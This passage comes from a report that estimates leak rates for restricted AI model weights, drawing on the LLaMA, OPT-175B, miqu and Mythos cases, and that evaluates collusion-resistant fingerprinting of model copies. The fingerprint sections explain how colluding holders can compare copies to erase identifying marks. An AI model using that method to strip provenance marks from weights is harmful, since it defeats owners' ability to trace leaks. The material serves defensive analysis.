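Selection bias matters much more than any of this. LLaMA is famous because it leaked, and it leaked unusually fast. A thousand people holding a file for seven days add up to only 19 holder-years. Suppose another developer gave similar weights to 1,000 researchers and a full year passed without a leak. Together, the two programmes would have one leak in 1,019 holder-years, or about 0.1% a year. Adding that one programme would cut the estimate more than thirtyfold, but journalists rarely write about programmes where nothing leaks. Meta had also shared an earlier model, OPT-175B, with researchers on request. An estimate from LLaMA alone leaves out all other programmes, so it is almost certainly too high for researcher programmes in general.

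Another problem with extrapolating an annual rate from one week is that it assumes holders are as likely to leak the file in the fiftieth week as in the first. Perhaps a small fraction of recipients will publish any interesting file as soon as they get it, and the rest never will. If so, the risk depends on how many people the operator admits and very little on how long they keep the weights.

Advice on how many people to admit depends heavily on whether the risk of a leak continues each year or comes only at admission. If each holder has a 3.6% chance of leaking the weights each year, a tier with 100 holders has a 97% chance of a leak in its first year. If all the risk comes at admission, and 1,000 admissions produced an even chance of a leak, 100 admissions carry a risk of only 6.7%. An operator who accepts a 5% risk could then admit 74 people. Stable Diffusion also seems to have leaked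 about a week after researchers first received it, which fits a risk concentrated at the start. But a high and constant rate would produce early leaks too, so these cases don't show which assumption is right.

### Why these programmes leaked

Meta vetted applicants lightly, judging them largely by their affiliation, and at least one had a working link within a week. This resembles the lower levels of the NTI framework more than level 4, where the developer also reviews the project. Stricter checks might not have identified the leaker, who may have been a genuine researcher with a good publication record, but they would have reduced the number of holders and therefore the risk.

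Meta also invited applications from the whole world at once. If it had started with 20 laboratories, it would have had some time to see how they handled the files and to notice that the links worked for anyone. Instead, exposure grew within days, before the company could learn from the first recipients.

Demand was very high, and it influenced volunteers as well as the original leaker. The torrent was slow, and Meta's text-generation code had poor default settings, so many early users thought the model was bad. Among the volunteers, Presser sped up the download and found better settings, and Gerganov removed the need for expensive hardware. A specialised protein model would attract fewer enthusiasts, so a leaker would have a smaller audience, but it would not necessarily attract fewer people with bad intentions.

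The LLaMA files were small enough to pass around. At two bytes per parameter, all four versions total about 236 gigabytes, and the smallest is 14 gigabytes. Meta could not detect an unauthorized transfer by its size, a method RAND hoped might work for the largest models, because approved researchers were supposed to download everything and Meta could not see what happened on their own networks.

No public account reports a penalty for the LLaMA leaker, although the link could probably be traced to a particular applicant. Meta directed its known legal efforts at websites. Presser spread the files openly and gave an interview about it. Biderman warned in The Verge that the leak would make it harder for people to release models to researchers. If so, it would mainly hurt researchers who had followed the rules.

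Finally, many of the people involved did not think the model was dangerous, and someone who sees a restriction as pointless has little reason to respect it. Presser thought the good would outweigh the bad at least tenfold, as Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported. Others disagreed, including the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish, who predicted a wave of personalized spam and phishing. A virologist who receives a model trained on dangerous pathogens is more likely to understand why it should stay private. Deliberate release should therefore be rarer among such holders than it was among LLaMA's, though their laptops are no harder to steal than anyone else's.

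## GPT-2, OPT-175B and AlphaFold 3: other weights shared on request

A fairer estimate of p than one based on LLaMA alone has to include programmes that aren't known for leaks. OpenAI shared its language model GPT-2 with a few research partners in 2019. Meta offered OPT-175B to approved researchers in 2022, the year before LLaMA. Since November 2024, Google DeepMind has given academics the weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. One of the three, OPT-175B, also seems to have leaked.

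### GPT-2's four partners

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version. OpenAI's *Better Language Models* cited concerns about malicious use as the reason. The company published progressively larger versions over the following months and the full one in November. Meanwhile, it worked with four organizations studying the model's risks. Cornell University tested whether readers believed its text, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute examined how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting generated text.

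The terms were much stricter than LLaMA's. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that a partner could use the model only for approved research and could not pass it to anyone else. The partner had to report on its work every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. Its liability was unlimited, which gave a university a strong reason to watch who copied the file. These agreements took extensive negotiation, so OpenAI could hardly have signed hundreds of them.

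The number of holders is uncertain even with four named partners. OpenAI gave each partner the model, a secure interface for generating text with it, or both, so some partners may never have had the weights. Cornell needed only text samples. The Texas researchers were studying fine-tuned versions of the model, work that would normally require the weights, and several people there may have had access to them.

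There is no known leak from any of the partners. In August 2019 OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet publicly released a language model of GPT-2's full size, although it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month, students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was possible. OpenAI acknowledged that even larger models were public by November. The restriction lost most of its value because other people could build the model themselves.

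### What a record without leaks can prove

Suppose N holders keep the weights for T years and nothing leaks. In the independent model, the probability of this is about exp(−pNT). A high p is hard to reconcile with a long clean record, and the usual cut-off is the value of p at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

exp(−pNT) = 0.05

p = −ln(0.05) / (NT) = 2.996 / (NT) ≈ 3 / (NT)

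By the rule of three, if there are zero leaks in NT holder-years, the leak rate p is below about 3/(NT) with 95% confidence. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone can't show that.

Four GPT-2 partners had the weights for half a year, which makes two holder-years if each partner counts as one holder. The rule then gives an impossible limit of 150% a year, because its approximation fails for such a short record. Solving (1 − p)² = 0.05 exactly gives 78%. If five people at each partner had the file, there were ten holder-years and the exact limit is 26%. Even at the 3.6% a year estimated from LLaMA, ten holder-years would pass without a leak 69% of the time. The GPT-2 programme may have been very safe, but it was too small and short to provide much evidence of that.

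A programme with 1,000 holders and no leak in two years would put p below 0.15% a year. That is much better, but still doesn't justify a large tier. At that rate, an operator who accepts a 5% risk of a leak can admit 34 people for one year. For the same risk, any clean record justifies less than 2% as many holder-years as it contains. To admit 100 holders for five years, an operator would need a record of about 29,000 holder-years without a leak.

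All this assumes that someone would have noticed a leak. If only a fraction d of leaks is discovered, the limit becomes 3/(dNT). If one leak in ten is discovered, the limit for the programme with 1,000 holders rises from 0.15% to 1.5%.

### OPT-175B's little-noticed leak

OPT is a family of language models that Meta built to match OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta published the versions with up to 66 billion parameters and gave out the largest, with 175 billion, only on request (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022, *OPT*). The rules on who could apply were the same as for LLaMA nine months later, and the licence allowed only non-commercial use.

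OPT-175B, unlike LLaMA, has a published count of recipients. Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022) reported on 26 July, twelve weeks after the launch, that more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had asked for the model. Meta had granted access to 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industrial laboratories. It gave priority to applicants with earlier publications, an institutional email address and a detailed research plan. Staff checked every request by hand before sending a download link.

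An apparent copy of the weights later appeared in a public Hugging Face folder called *OPT-175B-NumPy*. The uploader, Neko-Institute-of-Science, labelled the contents as the OPT-175B weights. The upload dates from October 2023 or earlier, and the same account was posting LLaMA weights in April of that year. The uploader may have been an approved recipient or may have found the files elsewhere, and nobody seems to have confirmed publicly that the set is complete. The folder had six likes a year or more after the upload, and anyone relying on news coverage would probably conclude that OPT-175B never leaked.

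If each of the 668 entities counts as one holder and the leak happened in October 2023, 17 months after the launch, the programme had run for about 946 holder-years. The method used for LLaMA then gives

p ≈ ln 2 / (NT) = 0.693 / 946 = 0.07% per year

That is about one-fiftieth of the LLaMA estimate. An earlier leak would mean a higher rate, but in March 2023 VICE described LLaMA as the first proprietary model from a major technology company to leak to the public, so VICE would have had to miss an earlier OPT leak. If OPT had leaked that month, p would be about 0.12%. Any approvals after July 2022 would lower both OPT estimates, as would counting everyone at a university who could access the file.

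OPT's holders were probably less likely to leak the file than LLaMA's, though luck could account for some of the gap between the two programmes. If both had the same p, the chance that OPT would last at least r times as many holder-years as LLaMA before its first leak is 1/(1 + r). LLaMA lasted 19 holder-years if it had 1,000 holders, which makes r about 49 and the chance 2%. This is suggestive, but LLaMA's headcount is a guess, and people study its leak partly because it came so fast.

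### AlphaFold 3's request form

Google DeepMind released the AlphaFold 3 weights on 11 November 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). Applicants fill in an online form with their name, institutional email address, Google account and a link to their organization's website. Google grants access at its sole discretion and aims to reply within two to three business days. These checks are close to level 2 of the NTI framework.

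In April 2026, the request form for Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* limited the weights to non-commercial organizations. Recipients could share them only with colleagues in the same organization and could not use the model's predictions to train a similar model. Each approved applicant's file contains a unique identifier tied to the request. Google also keeps download records, which it can use to investigate violations. By June 2026 Google DeepMind had put the source code under a licence that permits commercial use, but people could still use the weights only if they had received them directly from Google.

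Because the terms allow sharing within an organization, one approval can cover many people. Applicants have to say whether they intend to give other researchers in their organization access, for example through a central computing cluster. An administrator who answers yes could install one copy for hundreds of users. If those users could read the installed file, each would be a holder, but Google would have only one request on file.

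Some universities don't do this. Boston University tells people on its cluster to answer no, and requires each user to request, download and use a personal copy. Under Monash University's AlphaFold 3 instructions, the cluster supplies the software and reference databases, but users get the weights from Google and copy them to the cluster themselves.

Separate applications give Google a better list of holders, and a leaked copy would point to one person instead of a whole university. But they also leave many more copies on the system. Boston University lets users keep the file in a home directory or a project directory, and colleagues may be able to read the project directory. A single central copy would be easier to guard if administrators let the prediction software read it but blocked users from doing so. Otherwise, central installation makes it easier for every user to become a holder.

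There seems to be no public count of AlphaFold 3's recipients and no public report of a leak. The programme has run for just over two years, so if it had averaged 1,000 holders and none had leaked the weights, p would be below about 0.15% a year. With 10,000 holders, the limit would be 0.015%. But the OPT-175B case is a reason not to read too much into the lack of reports. The AlphaFold 3 file is only about one gigabyte, so a few laboratories could pass it around for years without anyone posting it online. The fingerprint would help only after Google obtained one of those copies.

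A single overlooked leak would raise the 95% limit only from 3/(NT) to about 4.7/(NT), or from 0.15% to 0.24% for 1,000 holders over two years.

### Demand, file size and substitutes

| Model | Known recipients | Size of weights | Public alternatives at the time | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | 4 organizations, some perhaps without the weights | About 3 GB at two bytes per parameter | Smaller versions, then replications | None reported |
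| OPT-175B | 668 entities by July 2022 | 350 GB | OPT versions up to 66 billion parameters; BLOOM | Apparent copy online by October 2023 |
| LLaMA | Not published | 14 GB for the smallest version | Models that needed far more hardware for similar results | Torrent after one week |
| AlphaFold 3 | Not published | About 1 GB | At least seven open models of similar design by 2026 | None reported |

LLaMA probably leaked so much sooner than OPT-175B because far more people could use it. The number of holders cannot explain the difference, since Meta ran both programmes for the same kinds of applicant and OPT had hundreds of approved recipients within three months. Alpa, an open-source project for running large models, said OPT required 350 gigabytes of memory on graphics processors. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) describes the company's own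 code as needing "only" 16 such processors. The weights came in 992 pieces, and joining them could take 700 gigabytes of ordinary memory. On Hugging Face's *OPT 175B NumPy* page, the uploader recalled using about 600 gigabytes of hard disk as a slow substitute for memory to convert the files.

This effort got users a model that roughly matched GPT-3. People who only wanted to try OPT-175B could use Alpa's hosted public demo. Those who wanted weights could download the 66-billion-parameter OPT or BLOOM, an open model of almost the same size as OPT-175B. LLaMA soon offered comparable quality on a laptop. An approved researcher would have had many more friends asking for a copy of LLaMA than of OPT-175B.

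AlphaFold 3's small file makes it by far the easiest of the four to copy, but it has no reported leak. Scientists did want the weights. Before Google released them, Dunbrack, a scientist who had urged the journal Nature not to publish the AlphaFold 3 paper without its code, told GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, that the lack of availability was "a big step backwards". Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University complained in the same article that research suffered without access to the weights. Many of these scientists can now get the file legally in a few days, so they have little reason to ask a colleague for an unauthorized copy. Those who only need predictions can use Google's free server, though it handles a narrower range of molecules.

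Companies can't get the weights from Google, so they would have the most reason to use a leaked copy if there were no alternatives. Hugging Face's *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package* collects seven open models built on AlphaFold 3's design, all under licences that permit commercial use. One of them, OpenFold3, comes from AlQuraishi's laboratory and its partners. The collection leaves out AlphaFold 3's own weights, which its maintainer says "are not here and will not be". In a test on one small protein, the best of the seven, Boltz-2, came within 0.52 ångströms of the measured structure, against 0.61 for AlphaFold 3, while the others were off by 0.67 to 1.75. A single easy protein is a weak basis for ranking models. Still, a company can download any of the seven for free, while using a leaked file would carry considerable legal risk.

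Substitutes lower p by giving people less reason to leak or steal the original, but they also reduce what the restriction protects. A pathogen model with no public equivalent would be worth restricting because nobody could get its capabilities elsewhere, so applicants whom the operator turned down would have no legal alternative. Its holders would probably be more careful than LLaMA's, but each copy would be a more attractive target than a copy of AlphaFold 3. An operator who based p on AlphaFold 3's apparently clean record would therefore risk underestimating it for such a model, even if the record really is clean.

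## Mistral's miqu and Anthropic's Mythos: failures through partner organizations

When a developer approves a whole company, it seldom knows how many employees and contractors will get access. In January 2024, for example, a customer's employee leaked weights that the French company Mistral had shared with a few early customers. In April 2026 it emerged that a small online group had been using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had reserved for selected organizations. Mistral could not recall its file, but the Mythos users had only hosted access, which Anthropic could end.

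### The miqu leak

Around 28 January 2024, someone using the name Miqu Dev uploaded a language model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. An anonymous user posted a link to it on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported that the model took prompts in the same format as Mistral's models, and Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Quantizing, the kind of compression that let LLaMA run on laptops, shrinks a 70-billion-parameter model from 140 gigabytes to 35 at four bits per parameter.

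Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was Mistral's and said that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 so that it could start work quickly with a few selected customers. It finished the main training on the day it released its first public model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, so the customers could have had the file for four months at most.

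Mensch commented on the model's Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", but he did not ask users to take the model down. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported no sign that the company planned to remove the file. Removal would have achieved little, because another user had soon posted an unquantized version, which is easier to train further. In early tests by enthusiasts, miqu matched or beat Mistral's best open model on most tasks, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. On some tests it also outperformed Mistral Medium, a stronger model that Mistral had not released openly. The leak therefore had a commercial cost, although Mensch played it down by calling the model old and saying that Mistral had distributed it "quite openly".

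Mensch did not say how many customers had the weights or how many of their employees could copy the file. Suppose five customers held the weights for four months, or 1.7 customer-years. The method applied to LLaMA then gives a leak rate of 42% per customer per year. If 100 people at each customer could copy the file, the rate per person is 0.42%. Applying the first rate to five customers or the second to 500 people gives the same 88% chance of a leak within a year. But an operator who applied the per-person rate to the five names on the approval list would expect a risk of only 2%. Both rates are probably too high, since miqu, like LLaMA, is well known only because it leaked.

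### Mythos Preview's unlisted users

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, together with a programme for defensive security work called Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that in testing the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had written working exploits for them. Anthropic therefore withheld general release and gave access to 12 launch partners (counting Anthropic itself) and around 40 other organizations, so that they could repair their own software before attackers had anything comparable.

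Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using Mythos regularly since the day Anthropic announced it. The group backed this up with screenshots and a live demonstration. It had gained access partly through a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The members reportedly avoided cybersecurity tasks to avoid notice. Bloomberg's source also claimed that they could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

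Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through one of its vendors' environments. It said it had no evidence of activity beyond that vendor or of any effect on its own systems. The company does not appear to have published the outcome, so outsiders don't know how many people used the model, when they lost access, or whether Anthropic's monitoring had detected anything before Bloomberg contacted the company.

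In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, was not surprised by the leak. He said that thousands of people probably had access through about 40 companies, and that each addition made it more likely that someone unsuitable would get in. His reasoning matches the independent model. With 51 outside organizations and, say, 20 users at each, 1,020 people would have access. If each had a 0.1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one incident within a year would be 64%.

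Lindner's argument is sound in general, but it does not explain this incident well. With the same numbers, the chance of an incident on the first day is only about 0.3%. No public account traces the group's access to the thousands of users at the partner companies. That access came partly through a contractor that Anthropic used to evaluate its models, and such a firm might not be on a list of Glasswing partners. Anthropic could have halved the number of partners without removing that route. To estimate its exposure, an operator has to count its suppliers' staff as well as its partners' employees, and allow for a common-cause failure that would occur with any number of partners.

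Lindner also thought that if an online forum could get in, China must already have done so. That is speculation, and it doesn't distinguish between obtaining the weights and obtaining a login. An intelligence service with the weights could use Mythos indefinitely, while one with only a login could use it only as long as Anthropic didn't notice.

### Switching off a hosted model

No report suggests that the forum's members obtained the weights. In the leak calculation, they were unauthorized users rather than holders, and the incident resembles a stolen password more than the miqu leak. The host can largely stop the harm by closing the account, but users keep any information they have already extracted. A hostile group could have spent two weeks looking for flaws in other people's software and kept whatever it found.

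Anthropic soon had to withdraw two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for a different reason. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, it received a US government order to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explained that the company would have to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that it had done so by the following evening.

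The host could also choose which users to cut off. Mythos Preview had reached roughly 200 organizations by then, about four times as many as at its launch. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some of them, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept the preview, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost it. Two weeks after the order, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and institutions, according to *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026). The government lifted the remaining export controls on 30 June (Global Trade Alert, *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

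Nobody could have controlled access to miqu once it leaked. A government could have banned its use, but enforcing the ban would have meant finding every copy. Mistral could not have restored access only to chosen customers, because the file was already public.

The difference in leak probability is even larger. If Anthropic had sent the weights of Mythos Preview to 200 organizations, and 20 people at each could have copied them, there would have been 4,000 outside holders. At a leak rate of 0.1% per holder per year, the chance of a leak within a year would have been 98%. With hosted access, those 4,000 people add nothing to N. Someone might still misuse or steal their accounts, so the host has to monitor them, but the host gets a chance to correct its mistakes.

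### What researchers lose without the weights

The June suspension also shows why researchers might not want to depend on a host. Customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 though they had broken no rules. According to Anthropic, the government seemed to be worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found only minor flaws that were already known. A research group halfway through a series of experiments would have had to stop unless it had the weights on its own computer, and foreign groups were the least likely to regain access soon.

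A host may also retire a model or replace it with a newer version. Other researchers then cannot repeat a published experiment, even if the paper describes every step.

More fundamentally, hosted access usually provides only the model's answers. A researcher studying how the network arrives at an answer has to read its internal values, and often has to change them to see what happens. Someone testing whether a model's safeguards survive further training has to be able to train it. For their work on fingerprints in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) altered the weights of five openly available models and recorded which internal components processed each piece of text. They could not have done this through an ordinary hosted service.

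Another difficulty is that users of a hosted model have to send their confidential data to the host. Liu and colleagues mention companies that run models on their own servers to keep sensitive data in-house. A hospital with patient records or a laboratory with unpublished genetic sequences may have the same need.

A host can meet some of these needs without giving out the file. It can train a version of the model to a researcher's specification, or run a researcher's own program next to the weights and return only the results, as RAND suggested for up to 100 people. This takes staff time, because someone has to check that the program does not send the weights out, and it is slower for the researcher than working on a local copy. But an operator could then reserve downloads for projects that cannot proceed without them, and many qualified scientists who could pass a check on identity and purpose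 would not need to become holders.

### How fingerprints identify a recipient

An operator that hands over weights can fingerprint each copy, as Google does with AlphaFold 3. The distributor hides a different code in each copy and records who received which code. Boneh and Shaw's *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data* described this method in the 1990s for software, documents, music and video.

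Such a code can be short if nobody tampers with it. Ten binary digits allow 1,024 codes, and 20 allow more than a million. Each doubling of the number of recipients requires only one more digit.

Boneh and Shaw studied the problem of collusion. A single holder cannot easily tell the mark from the rest of the file, but two holders can compare their copies, and any differences reveal parts of the mark. They can then alter those parts so that the code points to neither of them, or even points to someone innocent. Comparing copies does not reveal the parts where their codes agree, so those parts survive. A collusion-resistant code uses them to identify at least one of the colluders.

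Withstanding collusion requires a longer code. Let n be the number of recipients and c the largest number of colluders the code must withstand. The length of Boneh and Shaw's code grows in proportion to c⁴ log n, according to *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019). Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, reduced this to c² log(n/ε), where ε is the accepted probability of error, and proved that no code can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Doubling the number of colluders therefore multiplies the length by about four with Tardos's code and 16 with Boneh and Shaw's.

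Tardos achieved this by making the code random. For each position, the distributor randomly picks how common each symbol will be, then draws every recipient's symbol with those odds. When a pirated copy appears, the distributor compares it with each recipient's code and gives each recipient a score. A match adds more to the score if few recipients have that symbol. Innocent recipients match the pirated copy only by chance, while the colluders supplied the symbols in it, so over enough positions at least one colluder's score stands out.

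Later researchers made the method more efficient, and with the best decoders the required length approaches 2c² ln n. The table uses that formula.

| Recipients (n) | Positions needed for 2 colluders | For 5 colluders | For 10 colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 230 | 921 |
| 1,000 | 55 | 345 | 1,382 |
| 10,000 | 74 | 461 | 1,842 |

These are approximations for long codes, and a practical code needs some extra positions to keep false accusations rare. Going from 1,000 recipients to 10,000 lengthens the code by a third, while going from five colluders to ten quadruples it. An operator could easily fingerprint 10,000 copies, but that doesn't justify distributing them, because the probability of a leak grows much faster with the number of recipients than the code length does.

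### Fingerprints in language models

The theory assumes that the distributor can hide enough marks without degrading the product and that the marks survive ordinary use. Researchers have made considerable progress on both for language models in the past two years.

*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a model to give particular answers to secret questions. The questions look natural, and each answer is sensible but unlikely, so another model would rarely give the same ones. The owner can check a suspicious service by asking it the questions. Earlier methods could add a few hundred question-answer pairs at most before the model deteriorated. Nasery and colleagues added 24,576 to a model with 8 billion parameters without a significant loss of performance. When they added 8,192 pairs and then trained the model on other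 data, more than 60% of the pairs survived.

In their defence against collusion, the owner puts each question-and-answer pair in the copies of a random selection of recipients. Each time the suspicious model answers a question correctly, every recipient with that pair gets a point, and the owner identifies the recipient with the most points. In a simulation with 2,048 recipients, three of whom colluded, this almost always found a colluder once there were more than 2,048 pairs in total, with about 500 in each copy.

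Nasery and colleagues also prove that a certain number of pairs is enough for any strategy in which the colluders give the same answer whenever all their copies agree. For K colluders among N recipients, that number grows in proportion to 2^K × K^(K+1) × log(N/δ), where δ is the accepted chance of failing to identify any colluder. Adding recipients makes little difference, but going from two colluders to three multiplies the number by about 20, and adding a fourth multiplies it by about another 25. Nasery and colleagues are not worried by this, because colluders who run several copies for every query have to pay for all of them. That reasoning makes sense for a commercial service, but it is less reassuring about people who want to combine their copies once and publish the result.

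Liu and colleagues tested that second situation in November 2026. They work with mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through a few of many specialized subnetworks. Their fingerprint makes a model use particular subnetworks when it receives a secret phrase. The owner trains small add-ons to the weights, one for each possible symbol at each position of the code. To build a recipient's copy, the owner merges the add-ons that spell that person's code into the weights. With four symbols and 16 positions, 64 add-ons allow more than four billion codes, so the owner can mark a new copy without further training.

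When recipients did not collude, the method identified the right one every time among up to 10,000. The marks also survived further training and compression to four bits, which matters because people often compress leaked models, as with miqu. On average, the marked models kept 96.9% of their original accuracy across tests of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and reading.

The number of recipients matters when recipients collude. The table gives the largest group of colluders in which the owner could identify at least one member in every trial. Liu and colleagues tested groups of up to 100.

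| Code | Add-ons to train | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients | 10,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 symbols, 8 positions | 32 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 symbols, 16 positions | 64 | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 symbols, 32 positions | 128 | 100 | 20 | 8 |
| 16 symbols, 12 positions | 192 | 100 | 64 | 20 |

With more recipients, different groups of colluders are more likely to produce similar copies, and the owner then has to give up on identifying the colluders to avoid accusing the wrong people. Longer codes largely fix this. The results are much better than Tardos's theory would predict for such short codes because the colluders in the experiment combined their copies in one fixed way, which let the owner work out how often each symbol occurred among them. The theory covers colluders who choose the alteration that suits them best, so 16 positions may not always expose a group of eight.

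It is also hard to know whether any of these marks would survive a determined expert. *EverTracer* (2025), which introduces a method for proving who owns a stolen model, notes that researchers had not yet systematically studied deliberate attempts to erase such marks. Liu and colleagues tested several ways of erasing their marks, which mostly survived, but they were testing their own method. They also assumed an opponent with limited computing power, which excludes the governments that might most want a restricted model.

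### Which leaks a fingerprint might prevent

Boneh and Shaw expected the threat of detection to deter people from releasing unauthorized copies. This is plausible for some deliberate leaks. Someone who wants to impress an online forum may be deterred if the file can be traced to them. Fingerprints may also discourage approved researchers from passing the weights to an unapproved colleague, since any later leak would be traced to the registered researcher. This would limit the number of unlisted holders.

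The cases so far offer little evidence that the risk of being traced strongly deters leakers. The miqu file had a watermark, and the employee leaked it anyway. Mensch did not say whether each customer's copy had a different mark, whether the employee knew about the mark, or whether it helped Mistral identify the customer. LLaMA's leaker also left behind, perhaps by mistake, a link that Meta could probably have traced. A mark cannot deter people who don't know it exists, and those who do know may not fear it if nothing happened to earlier leakers. No public account reports a penalty for the miqu or LLaMA leak. Google's terms for AlphaFold 3 do tell applicants about the identifier in their copy, but the lack of a reported leak is weak evidence of deterrence because so many scientists can get the file legally.

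A fingerprint is much less effective against accidents and theft. A researcher who leaves a folder open to the internet does not expect anyone to find it, so the risk of being identified hardly affects the decision. A thief has even less to fear, because the code in a stolen copy identifies the victim. An operator that punishes whoever's code appears in a leaked copy will sometimes punish a person who followed the rules.

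The share of leaks that are deliberate therefore limits how much fingerprints can help. Suppose the leak rate is 0.1% per holder per year and half of it comes from deliberate release. An operator who accepts a 5% risk of a leak can then admit 51 holders for one year. If fingerprints prevent half of the deliberate leaks, the rate falls to 0.075% and the limit rises to 68. If they prevent all of them, the limit is still only 102. On these assumptions, fingerprints could justify a somewhat larger tier, but not one with thousands of holders.

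The mark can help the operator find the failure behind a leak. If the code leads to a university whose server was open to the public, the operator can warn others with the same setup and withhold the next model from that university until it fixes the problem. The mark may also show that a file circulating under another name is a restricted model, which would make leaks like OPT-175B's harder to overlook. But people who already have a copy can keep using it.

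## Classified information: leak rates and motives among cleared people

Programmes that share model weights are too few and too recent to show how often vetted people leak, or why. The US government has vetted people for access to secrets since the 1940s, and more than four million now have clearances. Its records suggest about 12 leaks per million cleared people per year, far below any estimate from model weights. That rate is too low to use for a tier, mainly because most cleared people have access to little that anyone would want.

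### Cleared people and reported leaks

A security clearance is an agency's decision, after a background investigation, that a person is trustworthy enough to see classified information. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) describes three levels (confidential, secret and top secret), which correspond to the damage that disclosure would do. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) gives the latest official count of people with clearances, 4,243,937 on 1 October 2019. The Congressional Research Service could find no newer public count in 2023, although a senior defence official told the Senate in March of that year that the total was still about 4.2 million.

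The count of cleared people may not be exact. The Government Accountability Office checked 305 clearance statistics from seven agencies, including numbers of cleared people, and found that 63% were inaccurate or incomplete (*Personnel Security Clearances*, 2025). But the number of leaks is much less certain than the number of people.

An agency that suspects a criminal leak of classified information can refer it to the Justice Department. The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit that tracks government secrecy, obtained the yearly totals of these referrals for 2009 to 2015 and considers them a rough guide to the number of separate leaks. The later totals below come from The Intercept's *Trump Administration Referred a Record Number of Leaks for Criminal Investigation* (2021).

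The number of cleared people also rose, from 4.7 million in 2010 (Federation of American Scientists [FAS], 2012) to 5.15 million in 2013 (FAS, *Security-Cleared Population Rises to 5.1 Million*, 2014), then fell to 4.25 million by 2015 (FAS, *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*). The 2017 headcount in the table is an estimate from the years around it.

| Year | Leak referrals | Cleared people (millions) | Referrals per million cleared people |
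|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 33 | 4.7 | 7 |
| 2013 | 55 | 5.15 | 11 |
| 2015 | 18 | 4.25 | 4 |
| 2017 | 120 | about 4 | 30 |
| 2019 | 71 | 4.24 | 17 |

From 2010 to 2019, agencies made about 550 referrals. If each cleared person counts as one holder, those ten years contain roughly 45 million holder-years, so

p ≈ 550 / 45,000,000 = 0.0012% per year

This rate is three times Grimes's PRISM rate but about a sixtieth of the rate estimated from OPT-175B. If it is taken at face value, an operator who accepts a 5% risk of a leak could give about 4,200 people access for one year.

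The Justice Department received another 55 referrals in 2020. There seems to be no public total for any later year, but referrals have continued. In April 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced two and said a third was imminent, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker.

### Why the referral rate is hard to use

A referral requires an agency to notice a leak and decide to report it, and nobody knows how many leaks go unnoticed. Agencies made 87 referrals in 2011 and 2012, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Hundreds of Classified Leaks Under Review by IC Inspector General* describes 375 files on unauthorized disclosures that the intelligence agencies' inspector general was reviewing at about that time. Prosecutors could not pursue most of these cases. Some were probably years old, so the files don't give a yearly rate, but they suggest that referral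 counts leave out many known leaks.

The number of referrals also depends on how keen an agency is to make them. Referrals rose nearly sevenfold between 2015 and 2017, when President Trump was demanding action against leakers. The Intercept's *CIA Drove Spike in Media Leak Investigation Requests Under Trump* (2021) found that the CIA sent 75 of the 120 referrals in 2017. In the previous ten years, the CIA had made 93% of its referrals in the same year it opened a file on the leak. In 2017 the share was 41%, because the agency was going back over leaks from the Obama years. David Laufman, who supervised leak investigations at the Justice Department, thought more referrals were weak. Much of the apparent jump in p therefore came from the agencies' behaviour, and the holders may have been leaking no more than before.

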